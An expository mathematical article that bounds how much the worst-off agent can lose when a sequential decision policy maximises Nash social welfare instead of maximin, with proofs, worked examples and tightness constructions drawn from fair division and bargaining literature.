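# How Much the Worst-Off Agent Can Lose When a Policy Maximises Nash Social Welfare Instead of the Minimum

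## What is being compared, and what does "price of fairness" mean here?

Nash social welfare is the product of the values that several parties receive from one decision. Economists and computer scientists use it to choose between options that favour different parties, by picking the option with the largest product. The rule is named after the mathematician John Nash, who derived it for two bargainers in 1950. Its best-known rival among fairness rules is maximin, which many writers associate with the philosopher John Rawls. Maximin compares the smallest value that any party receives under each option and picks the option where that value is largest.

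The product rule and maximin often pick different options, and the worst-off party then usually has less under the product rule than under maximin. But with n parties (two or more) and a decision-maker who may randomise between options, the smallest value under maximin is always less than n times the smallest value under the product rule.

The comparison matters wherever one decision-maker acts for many parties. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) gives the examples of regulators who reassign landing slots among airlines in bad weather and agencies that allocate donated organs to patients. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) begins with the example of automated systems that learn how to distribute vaccines.

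### Agents, policies and the achievable set

The affected parties are called agents and numbered from 1 to n. In the simplest case the decision-maker acts once, but often it makes a sequence of decisions, and early ones change what is possible later. Mandal and Gan model this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step under uncertainty. At each step the world is in some state s, the decision-maker takes an action a, and each agent i receives a reward rᵢ(s, a) between 0 and 1. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on s and a. The process ends after H steps.

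A policy is a rule that fixes, for every step and every state, the probability of each action. Its value to agent i is the total reward that the agent can expect from it:

Vᵢ(π) = expected value of rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … + rᵢ(s_H, a_H)

In this model, a single policy makes every decision for the agents, who differ only in how they value the result. Each policy produces a list of n values, one for each agent, and the achievable set contains every list that some policy can produce. Bertsimas and colleagues call it the utility set and trace the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson. A welfare rule's choice depends only on this set, so an airline problem and an organ problem with the same achievable set have the same solution.

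The shape of this set depends on whether the decision-maker can mix policies. If one policy gives two agents (1, 0) and another gives them (0, 1), tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between them gives each agent 1/2 in expectation. With mixing, every weighted average of two achievable lists is also achievable, which means the set is convex.

In a sequential problem, averaging two policies step by step differs from mixing them. Suppose there are two steps, each with a choice of left or right, and the decision-maker remembers the first choice when making the second. Agent 1 earns 1 if both choices are left; agent 2 earns 1 if both are right. "Always left" gives (1, 0) and "always right" gives (0, 1). A fresh coin toss at each step gives only (1/4, 1/4), because the two choices differ half the time. Mandal and Gan avoid this by averaging visit frequencies, the probabilities that a policy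 reaches state s and takes action a at step h. An agent's value is a sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so averaging the frequencies also averages the values. Some policy also produces the averaged frequencies. In the example, that policy chooses left or right with equal probability and then repeats its first choice, which gives (1/2, 1/2).

### Three rules and the loss ratio

Three rules for picking a policy will do for most purposes:

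- The sum rule maximises V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ.
- The Nash rule maximises V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ.
- The maximin rule maximises the smallest of V₁, …, Vₙ.

The sum rule, also called the utilitarian rule, maximises the total regardless of how it is divided among the agents. This need not matter when payments can even out the result afterwards. Bertsimas and colleagues address cases where such payments are not feasible, so an uneven outcome stays uneven.

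Suppose there are two agents and two actions, where action A gives the agents values (1, 10) and action B gives them (4, 4). If the decision-maker takes A with probability p and B otherwise, agent 1's expected value is 4 − 3p and agent 2's is 4 + 6p.

The sum is 8 + 3p, which grows with p, so the sum rule always takes A. The smaller value is 4 − 3p, which shrinks with p, so the maximin policy always takes B and secures 4 for both agents. The product is

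(4 − 3p)(4 + 6p) = 16 + 12p − 18p²

and it peaks where 12 − 36p = 0, at p = 1/3. The Nash policy therefore takes A one third of the time and gives the agents (3, 6).

| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Product | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (sum rule) | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| A one third of the time (Nash) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Always B (maximin) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

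Compared with maximin, the Nash policy lowers agent 1's value by a quarter and raises agent 2's by half. The product of their values rises because agent 2's proportional gain outweighs agent 1's proportional loss.

The loss ratio puts the cost to the worst-off agent into one number:

loss ratio = (maximin value) ÷ (smallest value under the Nash policy)

Here the ratio is 4/3. It is never below 1, since no policy has a smallest value above the maximin value. When mixing is possible and the maximin value is positive, the ratio also has only one possible value. Several policies may tie for the largest product, but each agent's value is the same under all of them. If two tied policies gave different values to any agent, an even mixture of the two would have a larger product than either.

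When the maximin value is zero, every policy leaves some agent with nothing, so every product is zero and the ratio is 0/0. Mandal and Gan exclude this case from their theorem and note that any Nash policy is then also a maximin policy. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara, 2024) sets 0/0 equal to 1, which also treats the case as no loss. The case is rare when policies can be mixed. If each agent had some policy that gave it a positive value, an even mixture of those policies would give everyone a positive value, so the maximin value is zero only when some agent gets nothing under every policy.

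Other measures of unfairness include the gap between the largest and smallest values and the Gini coefficient. Bertsimas and colleagues chose the smallest value partly because these alternatives can favour an outcome that is worse for the worst-off agent. In their example, (0.45, 0.55, 0.727) is more even than (0.5, 0.5, 0.87) by every alternative measure they list, but its worst-off agent has 0.45 instead of 0.5.

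*Cardinal Welfarism*, by Moulin, gives an example in which five agents share a room with one radio, and a manager divides the time among five stations. Agents 1 and 2 each like one station that nobody else likes. Agents 3, 4 and 5 each like two of the remaining three stations, and each of those stations has two fans. An agent's value is the share of time that a station it likes is on.

The sum rule never plays the stations that agents 1 and 2 like, so they get nothing. Maximin plays those two stations 2/7 of the time each and the other three 1/7 each, so everyone gets 2/7. The Nash rule plays each station 1/5 of the time, which gives agents 1 and 2 1/5 each and the other three agents 2/5 each. The loss ratio is 2/7 divided by 1/5, or 10/7. Moulin considers the Nash division a sensible compromise because agents with flexible tastes deserve some reward for them. That judgement depends on the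 values being matters of taste. If each station instead carries news from a different home town, and listening meets a need, Moulin finds the maximin division more convincing.

### Scale, zero and the origin of the product rule

Suppose agent 2's values in the two-action example were measured in different units, making each a tenth as large. Action A then gives (1, 1) and action B gives (4, 0.4). Every policy's product is also a tenth as large, so the Nash policy is unchanged and still takes A one third of the time. The maximin policy switches from always taking B to always taking A, which gives the worst-off agent 1. The loss ratio rises from 4/3 to 1/0.6, or 5/3.

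Moulin shows that the Nash rule is the only rule maximising some function of the agents' values that has this independence from individual scales. Moulin adds that, as a result, an agent gains nothing under the Nash rule by misstating how much it cares, whereas it gains by understating this under maximin and by overstating it under the sum rule. In the example, Agent 2 would gain under maximin by dividing its reported values by ten, because the policy would change from B to A and raise its true value from 4 to 10.

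From the start, the product rule did not depend on the units used to measure each person's gains. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can gain by cooperating, each with a numerical scale that represents only that person's preferences. Nash set the zero of each scale at the outcome without cooperation and left the units arbitrary. He also required that no other agreement be better for both people, that a symmetric situation give them equal gains, and that removing options they would not have chosen anyway change nothing. Only the agreement with the largest product of gains meets all these requirements.

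The proof rescales each agent's values so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No achievable pair can then add up to more than 2, because mixing a pair that has a larger sum with (1, 1) in the right proportion would give a product above 1. In the two-action example, agent 1's values are divided by 3 and agent 2's by 6. Action A becomes (1/3, 5/3) and action B becomes (4/3, 2/3), and both add up to 2.

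Nash also worked through a barter in which Bill and Jack own nine small goods between them. In the trade with the largest product of gains, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If these numbers are treated as comparable, there is also a maximin trade, in which Jack keeps the knife with probability 7/8 and both gain 6.75, so the loss ratio is 6.75/5 = 1.35. If all of Jack's numbers were doubled, the Nash trade would stay the same but the loss ratio would be only 1.08. Neither ratio would have meant anything to Nash, who regarded the units as arbitrary. The loss ratio therefore requires an assumption that the Nash rule does not, that a unit of value counts the same for every agent. Multiplying everyone's values by the same factor changes neither the policies nor the ratio.

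In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura took the product from bargaining and used it to rank outcomes for a whole society. Mandal and Gan adapted that article's axioms to sequential decisions and proved that the product is the only measure that satisfies all of them, up to relabelling of the welfare scores.

Both rules depend on where each agent's zero is set. Add 3 to agent 1's values in the original example, so that A gives (4, 10) and B gives (7, 4). The Nash policy now chooses A five sixths of the time instead of one third, and the maximin policy chooses it one third of the time instead of never. Adding the same amount to every agent's values doesn't change the maximin policy, but it can still change the Nash policy and the loss ratio. If we add 100 to all four original values, the Nash policy always chooses A, and the worst-off agent gets 101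 instead of the 104 that maximin would secure. The absolute loss grows from 1 to 3, while the loss ratio falls to about 1.03.

So a loss ratio is meaningful only if its zero point is. In Mandal and Gan's model, zero means no reward at any step. In their air traffic study, Bertsimas and colleagues measure an airline's value as the minutes of delay it saves relative to existing practice, so zero is the status quo. Some problems don't determine a zero point. In Moulin's example, a town must choose a site for a public facility that every resident wants close by. A resident's value can be measured as how much closer the facility is than some fixed distance, or than the farthest it could be from that resident's home. Both measures seem reasonable, and the Nash rule can select different sites under them. Maximin can too, depending on where people live.

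### Names and conversions

"Price of fairness" usually refers to a different loss, the fall in the sum of values when a decision-maker requires a fair outcome. Celine and colleagues credit two research groups with introducing the idea independently, and the groups measured it differently. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, in *The efficiency of fair division*, divide the largest possible total by the largest total that any fair allocation achieves. Bertsimas and colleagues use the percentage by which the total falls. In the two-action example, the Nash policy has a sum of 9 where 11 was possible, so its price of fairness is 11/9 as a ratio or about 18% as a percentage. The worst-off agent bears none of that loss, because its value rises from 1 under the sum rule to 3 under the Nash rule.

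Different papers use different names for the loss to the worst-off agent. Bertsimas and colleagues call it the price of efficiency. They treat maximin as the fairest member of a family of rules that runs from the sum through Nash to maximin, so moving away from maximin to get a larger total lowers the smallest value. Celine and colleagues, who study indivisible goods, call the same comparison the egalitarian price of fairness, even though they class the Nash rule as a notion of efficiency. Aumann and Dombb, in *The efficiency of fair division with connected pieces* (2015), measure the loss from fairness both in the sum and in the smallest value. Readers therefore have to check whether a reported "price of fairness" compares totals or minimums.

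Authors also report the loss in different forms. Bertsimas and colleagues use a percentage loss, Celine and colleagues use a ratio, and Mandal and Gan give the share of the maximin value that the Nash policy guarantees. If the loss ratio is L, the worst-off agent keeps 1/L of the maximin value and loses 1 − 1/L.

| Form | Formula | Two-action example | Radio example | Limit for n agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
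| Ratio | L | 4/3 | 10/7 | n |
| Share kept | 1/L | 3/4 | 7/10 | 1/n |
| Percentage loss | 1 − 1/L | 25% | 30% | 1 − 1/n |

When there are many agents, percentage losses can make large differences look small. The limit is a 90% loss with ten agents and a 99% loss with a hundred, but the share that the worst-off agent is sure to keep falls from a tenth to a hundredth.

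## Why can the worst-off agent never lose more than a factor of n?

When several numbers change by small percentages, their product changes by roughly the sum of those percentages. If one agent's value rises by 3% and another's falls by 1%, their product rises by about 2%. The Nash policy maximises the product of the agents' values, so no small change of policy can produce percentage gains that total more than the percentage losses.

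Switching from the Nash policy to another one can raise an agent's value by at most (n − 1) × 100%, which multiplies it by n. No agent can lose more than 100% of its value, so the percentage losses of the other n − 1 agents add up to at most (n − 1) × 100%. If the remaining agent gained more than that, a small step towards the other policy would raise the product of the agents' values, which is impossible because the Nash policy already maximises it.

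The steps have to be small because a complete switch can lower the product even when a partial one raises it. In the two-action example, action A gives the agents (1, 10) and action B gives them (4, 4). Starting from always B, a complete switch to A changes agent 1's value by −75% and agent 2's by +150%, and the product falls from 16 to 10. Taking A one tenth of the time changes the values by a tenth as much, −7.5% and +15%, to 3.7 and 4.6, and the product rises to 17.02. A small enough step raises the product because the percentage changes for the complete switch have a positive sum, +75%.

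At the Nash policy, which gives (3, 6), the two agents' percentage changes from switching to either A or B cancel. Switching to B would raise agent 1's value by a third and lower agent 2's by a third. Switching to A would lower agent 1's value by two thirds and raise agent 2's by two thirds.

### The proof

Mandal and Gan prove the bound for sequential decisions, and their first step is to describe each policy by its visit frequencies. Write q_h(s, a) for the frequency of state s and action a at step h. A list of non-negative numbers describes some policy exactly when it satisfies two sets of equations:

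Σₐ q₁(s, a) = ρ(s)

Σₐ q_{h+1}(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a} q_h(s′, a) P(s′, a, s)

Here ρ(s) is the probability that the process starts in state s, and P(s′, a, s) is the probability that action a in state s′ leads to state s. The first equation means that the frequencies of all actions in a state at step 1 add up to the probability of starting there. The second means that the frequencies at any later step add up to the probability of arriving there from the step before. Dividing q_h(s, a) by the total frequency of state s at step h gives the probability of taking action a there, which turns a list back into a policy. In states that the policy never reaches, the action probabilities can be anything.

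All these equations are linear, so if two lists satisfy them, every weighted average of the two does as well, and the agents' values average in the same way. Mandal and Gan use the same description to find a maximin policy by solving a linear program, and a Nash policy by maximising a concave function, for which efficient methods exist.

The rest of the proof needs only one consequence of this linearity. Let Vᵢ be agent i's value under the Nash policy and Wᵢ its value under any other policy. For every t between 0 and 1, some policy gives each agent i the value

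Vᵢ + t(Wᵢ − Vᵢ)

so the decision-maker can move from the Nash policy towards the other policy in steps of any size.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and it is largest where the product is largest. The Nash policy therefore maximises log V₁ + … + log Vₙ. As t increases from 0, this sum cannot rise at first, because it starts at its maximum. The logarithm of agent i's value changes at an initial rate of (Wᵢ − Vᵢ)/Vᵢ, which is the agent's proportional gain or loss from the complete switch. Hence

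(W₁ − V₁)/V₁ + … + (Wₙ − Vₙ)/Vₙ ≤ 0

Each term equals Wᵢ/Vᵢ − 1, and there are n of them. Adding n to both sides gives the sum-of-ratios inequality:

**W₁/V₁ + W₂/V₂ + … + Wₙ/Vₙ ≤ n**

Mandal and Gan differentiate the product instead of its logarithm. The product is then a common factor on the left-hand side, and since it is positive, dividing by it gives the same inequality.

No ratio is negative, so none can exceed n. Therefore, Wᵢ is at most n × Vᵢ for every agent and every alternative policy.

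### Checking the inequality

Three examples from the previous section show the inequality at work, with the maximin policy as the alternative.

| Example | n | Nash values | Maximin values | Ratios | Sum of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | 2 | 3, 6 | 4, 4 | 4/3, 2/3 | 2 |
| Shared radio | 5 | 1/5, 1/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 2/7 each | 10/7, 10/7, 5/7, 5/7, 5/7 | 5 |
| Bill and Jack's barter | 2 | 12, 5 | 6.75, 6.75 | 0.5625, 1.35 | 1.9125 |

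The first two sums are exactly n because of how the Nash policy mixes the options. When the Nash policy is compared with itself, each agent's ratio is 1, so the ratios add up to n. If the policy is a mixture, this total is also the weighted average of the sums for the options it mixes. None of those sums can exceed n, so all of them must equal n. In the radio example, the Nash policy uses all five stations, so any other division of the time among them also has a sum of 5. In the barter, the trade with the largest product involves no randomising, and the sum for the maximin trade is less than 2.

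The converse also holds, so the inequality can be used to test whether a policy is a Nash policy. If a policy gives every agent a positive value and the ratios for every alternative add up to at most n, their average is at most 1. The geometric mean of non-negative numbers never exceeds their average, so the product of the ratios is also at most 1, and no alternative has a larger product of agents' values. Only unmixed options need checking, because the sum for a mixture is an average of the sums for its parts. In the two-action example, the sums are 1/3 + 5/3 = 2 for A and 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 for B, so (3, 6) has the largest product.

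### From each agent to the worst-off agent

Mandal and Gan state in their theorem that each agent gets at least 1/n of the value under the Nash policy that the same agent would get under the maximin policy. The loss ratio instead compares the smallest value under each policy, and these two values may belong to different agents.

Let m be the maximin value, let the W's be the agents' values under the maximin policy, and let agent k be the one with the least under the Nash policy. Then

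Vₖ ≥ Wₖ/n ≥ m/n

The first step applies the theorem to agent k. The second holds because the maximin policy gives every agent at least m, so agent k need not be the worst-off agent under that policy. The loss ratio m/Vₖ is therefore at most n.

Suppose a third agent joins the two-action example and receives 3.5 whatever the decision-maker does. Always taking B now gives (4, 4, 3.5), which is a maximin policy with agent 3 worst off. The third agent's constant value doesn't change which policy maximises the product, so the Nash policy still takes A one third of the time and gives (3, 6, 3.5), with agent 1 worst off. Agent 1 gets three quarters of what it would get if the policy always took B, well above the one third that the theorem guarantees. The loss ratio is 3.5/3, or 7/6, which is smaller than agent 1's ratio of 4/3.

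Only the second step needs a common unit of value. Each ratio Wᵢ/Vᵢ compares two values for the same agent, so the guarantee for each agent holds even when gains cannot be compared between people, as in Nash's bargaining problem.

The loss ratio is also strictly below n. For agent k's ratio to equal n, all the other ratios would have to be zero, so every other agent would get nothing under the maximin policy. But that policy gives each of them at least m, which is positive.

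Keeping the other agents' ratios in the calculation gives a sharper limit. Every Wᵢ is at least m, so m/V₁ + … + m/Vₙ is at most n, and therefore

m ≤ n ÷ (1/V₁ + … + 1/Vₙ)

The right-hand side is the harmonic mean of the agents' values under the Nash policy. Anyone who knows these values can bound the worst-off agent's loss without computing the maximin policy. In the two-action example, the harmonic mean of 3 and 6 is 4, which equals the maximin value. In the barter, the harmonic mean of 12 and 5 is about 7.06, slightly above the maximin value of 6.75.

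If the Nash policy gives everyone the same value, the harmonic mean equals that value, so the worst-off agent loses nothing. A large loss requires large inequality under the Nash policy. With two agents, if the better-off one has r times as much as the other, the loss ratio is at most 2r/(r + 1). This bound is 4/3 when r is 2, 1.8 when r is 9, and 1.98 when r is 99.

The proof divides by each agent's value under the Nash policy, so these values must all be positive. They are when the maximin value is positive, because the maximin policy then gives a positive product of values. The Nash policy's product is at least as large, so no agent gets zero under it.

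When the maximin value is zero, the agent-by-agent guarantee fails, because every policy has a Nash product of zero and all policies tie. If one of three agents gets nothing under every policy, the Nash rule may select a policy that also gives the other two nothing, even if another policy would give them a great deal. If the decision-maker instead maximises the product of the other two agents' values, the guarantee holds for those two with a factor of 2, provided some policy gives both of them something.

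### Each agent keeps 1/n of its personal best

An agent's personal best is the highest value it could get if the decision-maker chose the policy for that agent alone. The sum-of-ratios inequality holds for every alternative policy, including the one that agent i likes most. With Bᵢ for agent i's personal best, it follows that

Vᵢ ≥ Bᵢ/n

This guarantee is stronger than the one relative to the maximin policy, because the maximin policy can't give any agent more than its personal best. In the two-action example, the personal bests are 4 and 10, so the Nash policy must give the agents at least 2 and 5. It gives them 3 and 6.

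An agent can end up with exactly 1/n of its personal best. In the two-step problem from the previous section, each agent's personal best is 1, and the Nash policy gives each 1/2. The worst-off agent loses nothing compared with maximin, which also gives both agents 1/2.

The fraction 1/n can be understood as an equal share of control. If an agent has one chance in n of choosing the policy, that chance alone gives it an expected value of 1/n of its personal best. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare*, explain a requirement called Individual Fair Share this way. In their model, a public budget of 1 is divided among projects, and an agent's value is the share that goes to projects it approves of. Each agent's personal best is the whole budget, so its fair share is 1/n.

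Writers on fair division call the same guarantee proportionality. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions*, state it for goods that a decision-maker can split into portions of any size, where an agent's personal best is its value for receiving everything. They give a direct proof. Start from the Nash allocation, choose a small number ε, and divide every agent's portions by 1 + ε. This frees a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of each good, all of which goes to agent i. The product of the agents' values is then multiplied by

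(1 + εBᵢ/Vᵢ) ÷ (1 + ε)ⁿ

For small ε, the numerator grows at the rate Bᵢ/Vᵢ and the denominator at the rate n. If Bᵢ/Vᵢ were greater than n, the new allocation would have a larger product than the Nash allocation, which is impossible because the Nash allocation maximises the product. For example, with two agents, a ratio of 3 and ε = 0.1, the product would be multiplied by 1.3/1.21, a rise of about 7%.

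Huang and colleagues also give an example in which a daycare centre divides two packs of chocolates and two packs of gummy bears between Alice and Bob. Alice values a pack of chocolates at 100 and a pack of gummy bears at 15; Bob values them at 1 and 10. Alice's personal best is 230 and Bob's is 22, so proportionality requires at least 115 for Alice and 11 for Bob. The Nash rule gives Alice the chocolates, which she values at 200, and Bob the gummy bears, which he values at 20.

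Maximin has no such guarantee. If the children's values are comparable, maximin gives Bob all the gummy bears and about 1.78 packs of the chocolates, which leaves each child with a value of about 21.8. Alice then has less than a tenth of her personal best. Compared with the Nash rule, Bob's value is about 9% higher and Alice's is 89% lower.

### Where the inequality comes from

Nash's 1950 proof already covers the two-agent case. Once gains are rescaled so that the solution is (1, 1), the two people's gains sum to at most 2 under any agreement. The rescaling divides each person's gain by their gain under the solution, so this is a bound on the sum of those ratios.

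For larger numbers of agents, the inequality is closely associated with research on communication networks, where many connections share links of limited capacity. An allocation of transmission rates is proportionally fair if the proportional changes in the rates add up to zero or less when switching to any other feasible allocation. This is the sum-of-ratios inequality with n subtracted from both sides. *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness* (2007) credits the criterion to Frank Kelly and defines it as maximising a sum of logarithms. Proportional fairness is a stronger condition than proportionality because it limits the sum of the agents' ratios, whereas proportionality only limits each ratio separately.

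A small network of two links, each with capacity 1, illustrates the criterion. One long connection uses both links, and two short connections use one link each. Maximin gives all three connections a rate of 1/2. The Nash rule gives the long connection 1/3 and each short one 2/3, because the long connection takes up capacity on both links. Switching from the Nash rates to the maximin rates raises the long connection's rate by 50% and lowers each short one's by 25%, so the percentage changes add up to zero. The loss ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/3, or 3/2.

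In a large network, no central decision-maker needs to calculate the product. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) studied algorithms that generalise a simple scheme in which each sender raises its rate by fixed amounts and cuts it by a percentage when the network is congested. They proved that these algorithms are stable around an optimum characterised by a proportional fairness criterion.

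Tang and colleagues applied the inequality directly to the worst-off agent's loss in budget division. They derived it in the same way, from the fact that a small step away from the Nash solution cannot raise the sum of logarithms. If the worst-off agent's share of the maximin value fell below a certain level, that agent's ratio would be large. The other ratios could not be very small, because no agent's value can exceed the whole budget, so the ratios would add up to more than n, which is impossible. This argument gives a limit smaller than n for budget division because it uses the other agents' ratios instead of discarding them.

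### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on the following conditions:

- **Mixing.** The decision-maker must be able to move gradually from the Nash policy towards the alternative. Exact averages are not necessary. It is enough that some policy gives every agent at least the average, because its product is then at least as large. Without mixing, the bound can fail.
- **Expected values.** If mixing means randomising, agents must value a lottery at the average of its outcomes. Nash derived this property from assumptions about each person's preferences, such as being able to rank any two prospects. Divisible goods and transmission rates can be averaged without any lottery.
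- **A true maximum.** A policy with the largest product must exist, and the decision-maker must use it. Nash ensured existence by assuming that the achievable set is bounded and includes its boundary. With finitely many states, actions and steps, this is automatic.
- **A positive maximin value.** Otherwise the ratios may involve division by zero.
- **Non-negative values.** If some values could be negative, two negative values would have a positive product, and the rule could favour a policy that harms both agents. Nash avoided this by considering only agreements in which neither person loses. The personal-best guarantee also needs the condition for the alternative policy. If (1, 1) had the largest product and (5, −3) were achievable, the ratios would add up to only 2, but agent 1's personal best would be at least five times its Nash value.
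- **A common unit.** Only the final comparison between the smallest values needs one.

The argument does not depend on the number of steps, the number of states or the upper limit of 1 on rewards. It also holds when agents have very different personal bests, and however much their interests conflict or coincide.

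## How close to n can the loss come?

No number smaller than n would work as a general bound. Whatever target one picks below n, some problem with n agents has a loss ratio above it. A single decision between two actions is enough:

| | Agent 1 | Each of the other n − 1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0 | 1 |
| Action b | d | d |

Here d is a small positive number. Agent 1 gets something only from b, while all the others much prefer a.

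### Working out the two policies

Suppose the decision-maker plays b with probability x and a otherwise. Agent 1's value is xd, and each other agent's value is 1 − x(1 − d). Agent 1 never has more than the others, so the maximin policy maximises agent 1's value by always playing b, which gives a maximin value of d.

The Nash policy maximises the product

xd × (1 − x(1 − d))ⁿ⁻¹

or, equivalently, its logarithm, log x + log d + (n − 1) log(1 − x(1 − d)). The logarithm stops rising where

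1/x = (n − 1)(1 − d) ÷ (1 − x(1 − d))

The left-hand side is the rate of agent 1's proportional gain as x increases, and the right-hand side is the combined rate of the others' proportional losses. Multiplying out gives 1 − x(1 − d) = (n − 1)(1 − d)x, and therefore

x = 1/(n(1 − d))

This is a possible probability only if d is at most 1 − 1/n. For larger d, action b is good enough for everyone that the Nash policy always plays it too, and the worst-off agent loses nothing. Otherwise agent 1 gets d/(n(1 − d)), the others get 1 − 1/n each, and

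**loss ratio = n(1 − d)**

With ten agents and d = 0.01, the Nash policy plays b about 10.1% of the time. Agent 1 gets about 0.00101, where maximin would secure 0.01, so the loss ratio is 9.9. Each of the other nine agents gets 0.9. Compared with always playing b, the Nash policy divides agent 1's value by 9.9 but multiplies each other agent's value by 90, so the product of all ten values is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as large.

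These numbers satisfy the sum-of-ratios inequality with equality. Agent 1's ratio is 9.9. Each of the other nine agents has a ratio of 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, and those nine ratios add up to 0.1, so the total is 10.

The loss ratio for other values of n and d is:

| d | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 4.95 | 9.9 | 99 |
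| 0.001 | 1.998 | 4.995 | 9.99 | 99.9 |

Every entry is 1 − d times its bound, regardless of the number of agents. For the loss to reach 99% of the bound, action a must be a hundred times as good as b for the majority, but a only has to be twice as good for the loss to reach half the bound. With 100 agents and d = 0.5, agent 1 gets 0.01 instead of 0.5.

Longer problems allow losses just as large. Repeating the same decision over H steps multiplies every value by H and leaves the ratio unchanged.

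### Why the loss grows with the number of agents

Unlike maximin, the Nash rule takes account of how many agents want each action. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies choices in which each agent likes or dislikes each option, and an agent's value is the probability of an option it likes. Suppose the agents fall into camps, where members of the same camp like the same options and different camps have no liked option in common. If a camp of k agents receives a share λ of the probability, the Nash product contains the factor λᵏ, one λ for each member. The product is largest when each camp's share of the probability equals its share of the agents.

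*Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2020) gives an example with ten agents and two actions. Four agents get 1 from the first action and nothing from the second, and the other six get the reverse. The Nash rule plays the first action 40% of the time and the second 60%. Maximin would play each half the time, so the loss ratio is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25.

In the near-worst case, one agent's preferences oppose those of the other nine, and b is worth so little to the nine that they almost form a separate group. The Nash policy therefore plays b about a tenth of the time. Agent 1 gets only 0.01 from b, but this doesn't affect that share, because changing an agent's units doesn't change the Nash policy.

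The size of a camp doesn't affect maximin. Aziz and colleagues point out that adding an agent whose preferences duplicate another's never changes the result of their egalitarian rule, a version of maximin with a tie-break. In the example with d = 0.01, maximin always plays b whether agent 1 faces one opponent or nine. The Nash policy plays b 50.5% of the time against one opponent and 10.1% against nine, and the loss ratio rises from 1.98 to 9.9.

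Other rules that protect groups in proportion to their size do no better for agent 1 here. Aziz and colleagues define a requirement called Unanimous Fair Share, under which a group with identical preferences must get an option it likes with a probability at least equal to its share of the agents. The natural extension to this example is that the nine like-minded agents should each get at least 90% of their personal best of 1. Then 1 − 0.99x must be at least 0.9, so x can be at most 10.1%, which is exactly how often the Nash policy plays b. Any rule with this group guarantee must therefore reduce agent 1's payoff by a factor of at least 9.9.

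### Why the ratio never equals n

A policy that gives every agent an equal say can leave the worst-off agent with exactly 1/n of the maximin value. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) defines a policy as procedurally fair if each agent controls 1/n of the probability and that whole share goes to the agent's favourite actions. In the ten-agent example, agent 1's tenth goes to b and the rest goes to a, so agent 1 gets 0.001, one tenth of the maximin value.

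The Nash policy plays b slightly more often than that because b still gives the other agents something. Each of them loses 0.99 instead of 1 when b replaces a, so the switch reduces the product slightly less.

The loss ratio falls short of n by nd, the sum of the other agents' ratios, which is 0.1 in the ten-agent case. This gap shrinks with d but would reach zero only at d = 0. In that case b would give nobody anything, so the maximin value would be zero and the loss ratio undefined.

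As the previous section showed, the loss ratio stays below n whenever the maximin value, m, is positive. If no policy gives any agent more than M, each of the other agents' ratios is at least m/M, so the loss ratio is at most

n − (n − 1)m/M

With ten agents, m = 0.01 and M = 1, this limit is 9.91, barely above the example's 9.9.

### Mandal and Gan's version

Mandal and Gan use almost the same problem to prove that the bound is tight, except that action a gives agent 1 a reward of dⁿ instead of zero. Always playing a and always playing b then have the same product, dⁿ, and any mixture of the two has a larger product.

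As in the earlier examples, the sum of ratios is exactly n for each action that the Nash policy mixes. Write V₁ for agent 1's value under the Nash policy and V for each other agent's value. Then

d/V₁ + (n − 1)d/V = n  (action b)

dⁿ/V₁ + (n − 1)/V = n  (action a)

Multiplying the equation for a by d and subtracting it from the equation for b removes V. What is left gives the loss ratio, d/V₁:

loss ratio = n(1 − d)/(1 − dⁿ)

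For ten agents and d = 0.01, this again comes to about 9.9. So the large loss does not depend on agent 1 getting exactly nothing from a. In the appendix, Mandal and Gan print the logarithm of the product where its derivative belongs, but the condition they then solve is correct.

Their theorem gives tightness in an additive form: for any δ > 0, there is a problem in which some agent's value under the Nash policy is at most 1/n of its value under the maximin policy, plus δ. A problem with small values can meet this condition without any loss. If the only available action gives every agent δ, each agent gets δ under both rules, which is less than δ/n + δ. In the example in their appendix, the share of its maximin value that agent 1 keeps tends to 1/n as d tends to zero, which is a stronger result than the theorem's.

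The loss can also be large when the Nash policy doesn't randomise. With ten agents and d = 0.01, suppose action a gives agent 1 a reward of 1/991, or about 0.00101. The Nash policy then always plays a. Switching from a to b multiplies agent 1's reward by 9.91 and each of the other nine agents' rewards by 0.01. These ratios sum to exactly 10, so b passes the test from the previous section and no mixture has a larger product. The loss ratio is 9.91, the largest possible when the maximin value is 0.01 and no agent can get more than 1.

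### What a loss close to n requires

The loss comes close to n only when one agent's interests are opposed to those of all the others, who gain enormously from an action that gives that agent little or nothing. The sum-of-ratios inequality shows how far a problem can depart from this pattern before the loss shrinks.

The loss can come close to n only if a single agent loses that much. If k agents all lose by the same factor, their ratios add up to k times that factor, so the factor is at most n/k. Suppose two of the ten agents, instead of one, get nothing from a. With d = 0.01, the Nash policy then plays b twice as often, about 20.2% of the time, and the loss ratio falls from 9.9 to 4.95.

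The others must also end up with far more than the losing agent. The limit given earlier for two agents, 2r/(r + 1), extends to n agents if r is the harmonic mean of the others' values under the Nash policy, divided by the worst-off agent's value:

loss ratio ≤ nr/(r + n − 1)

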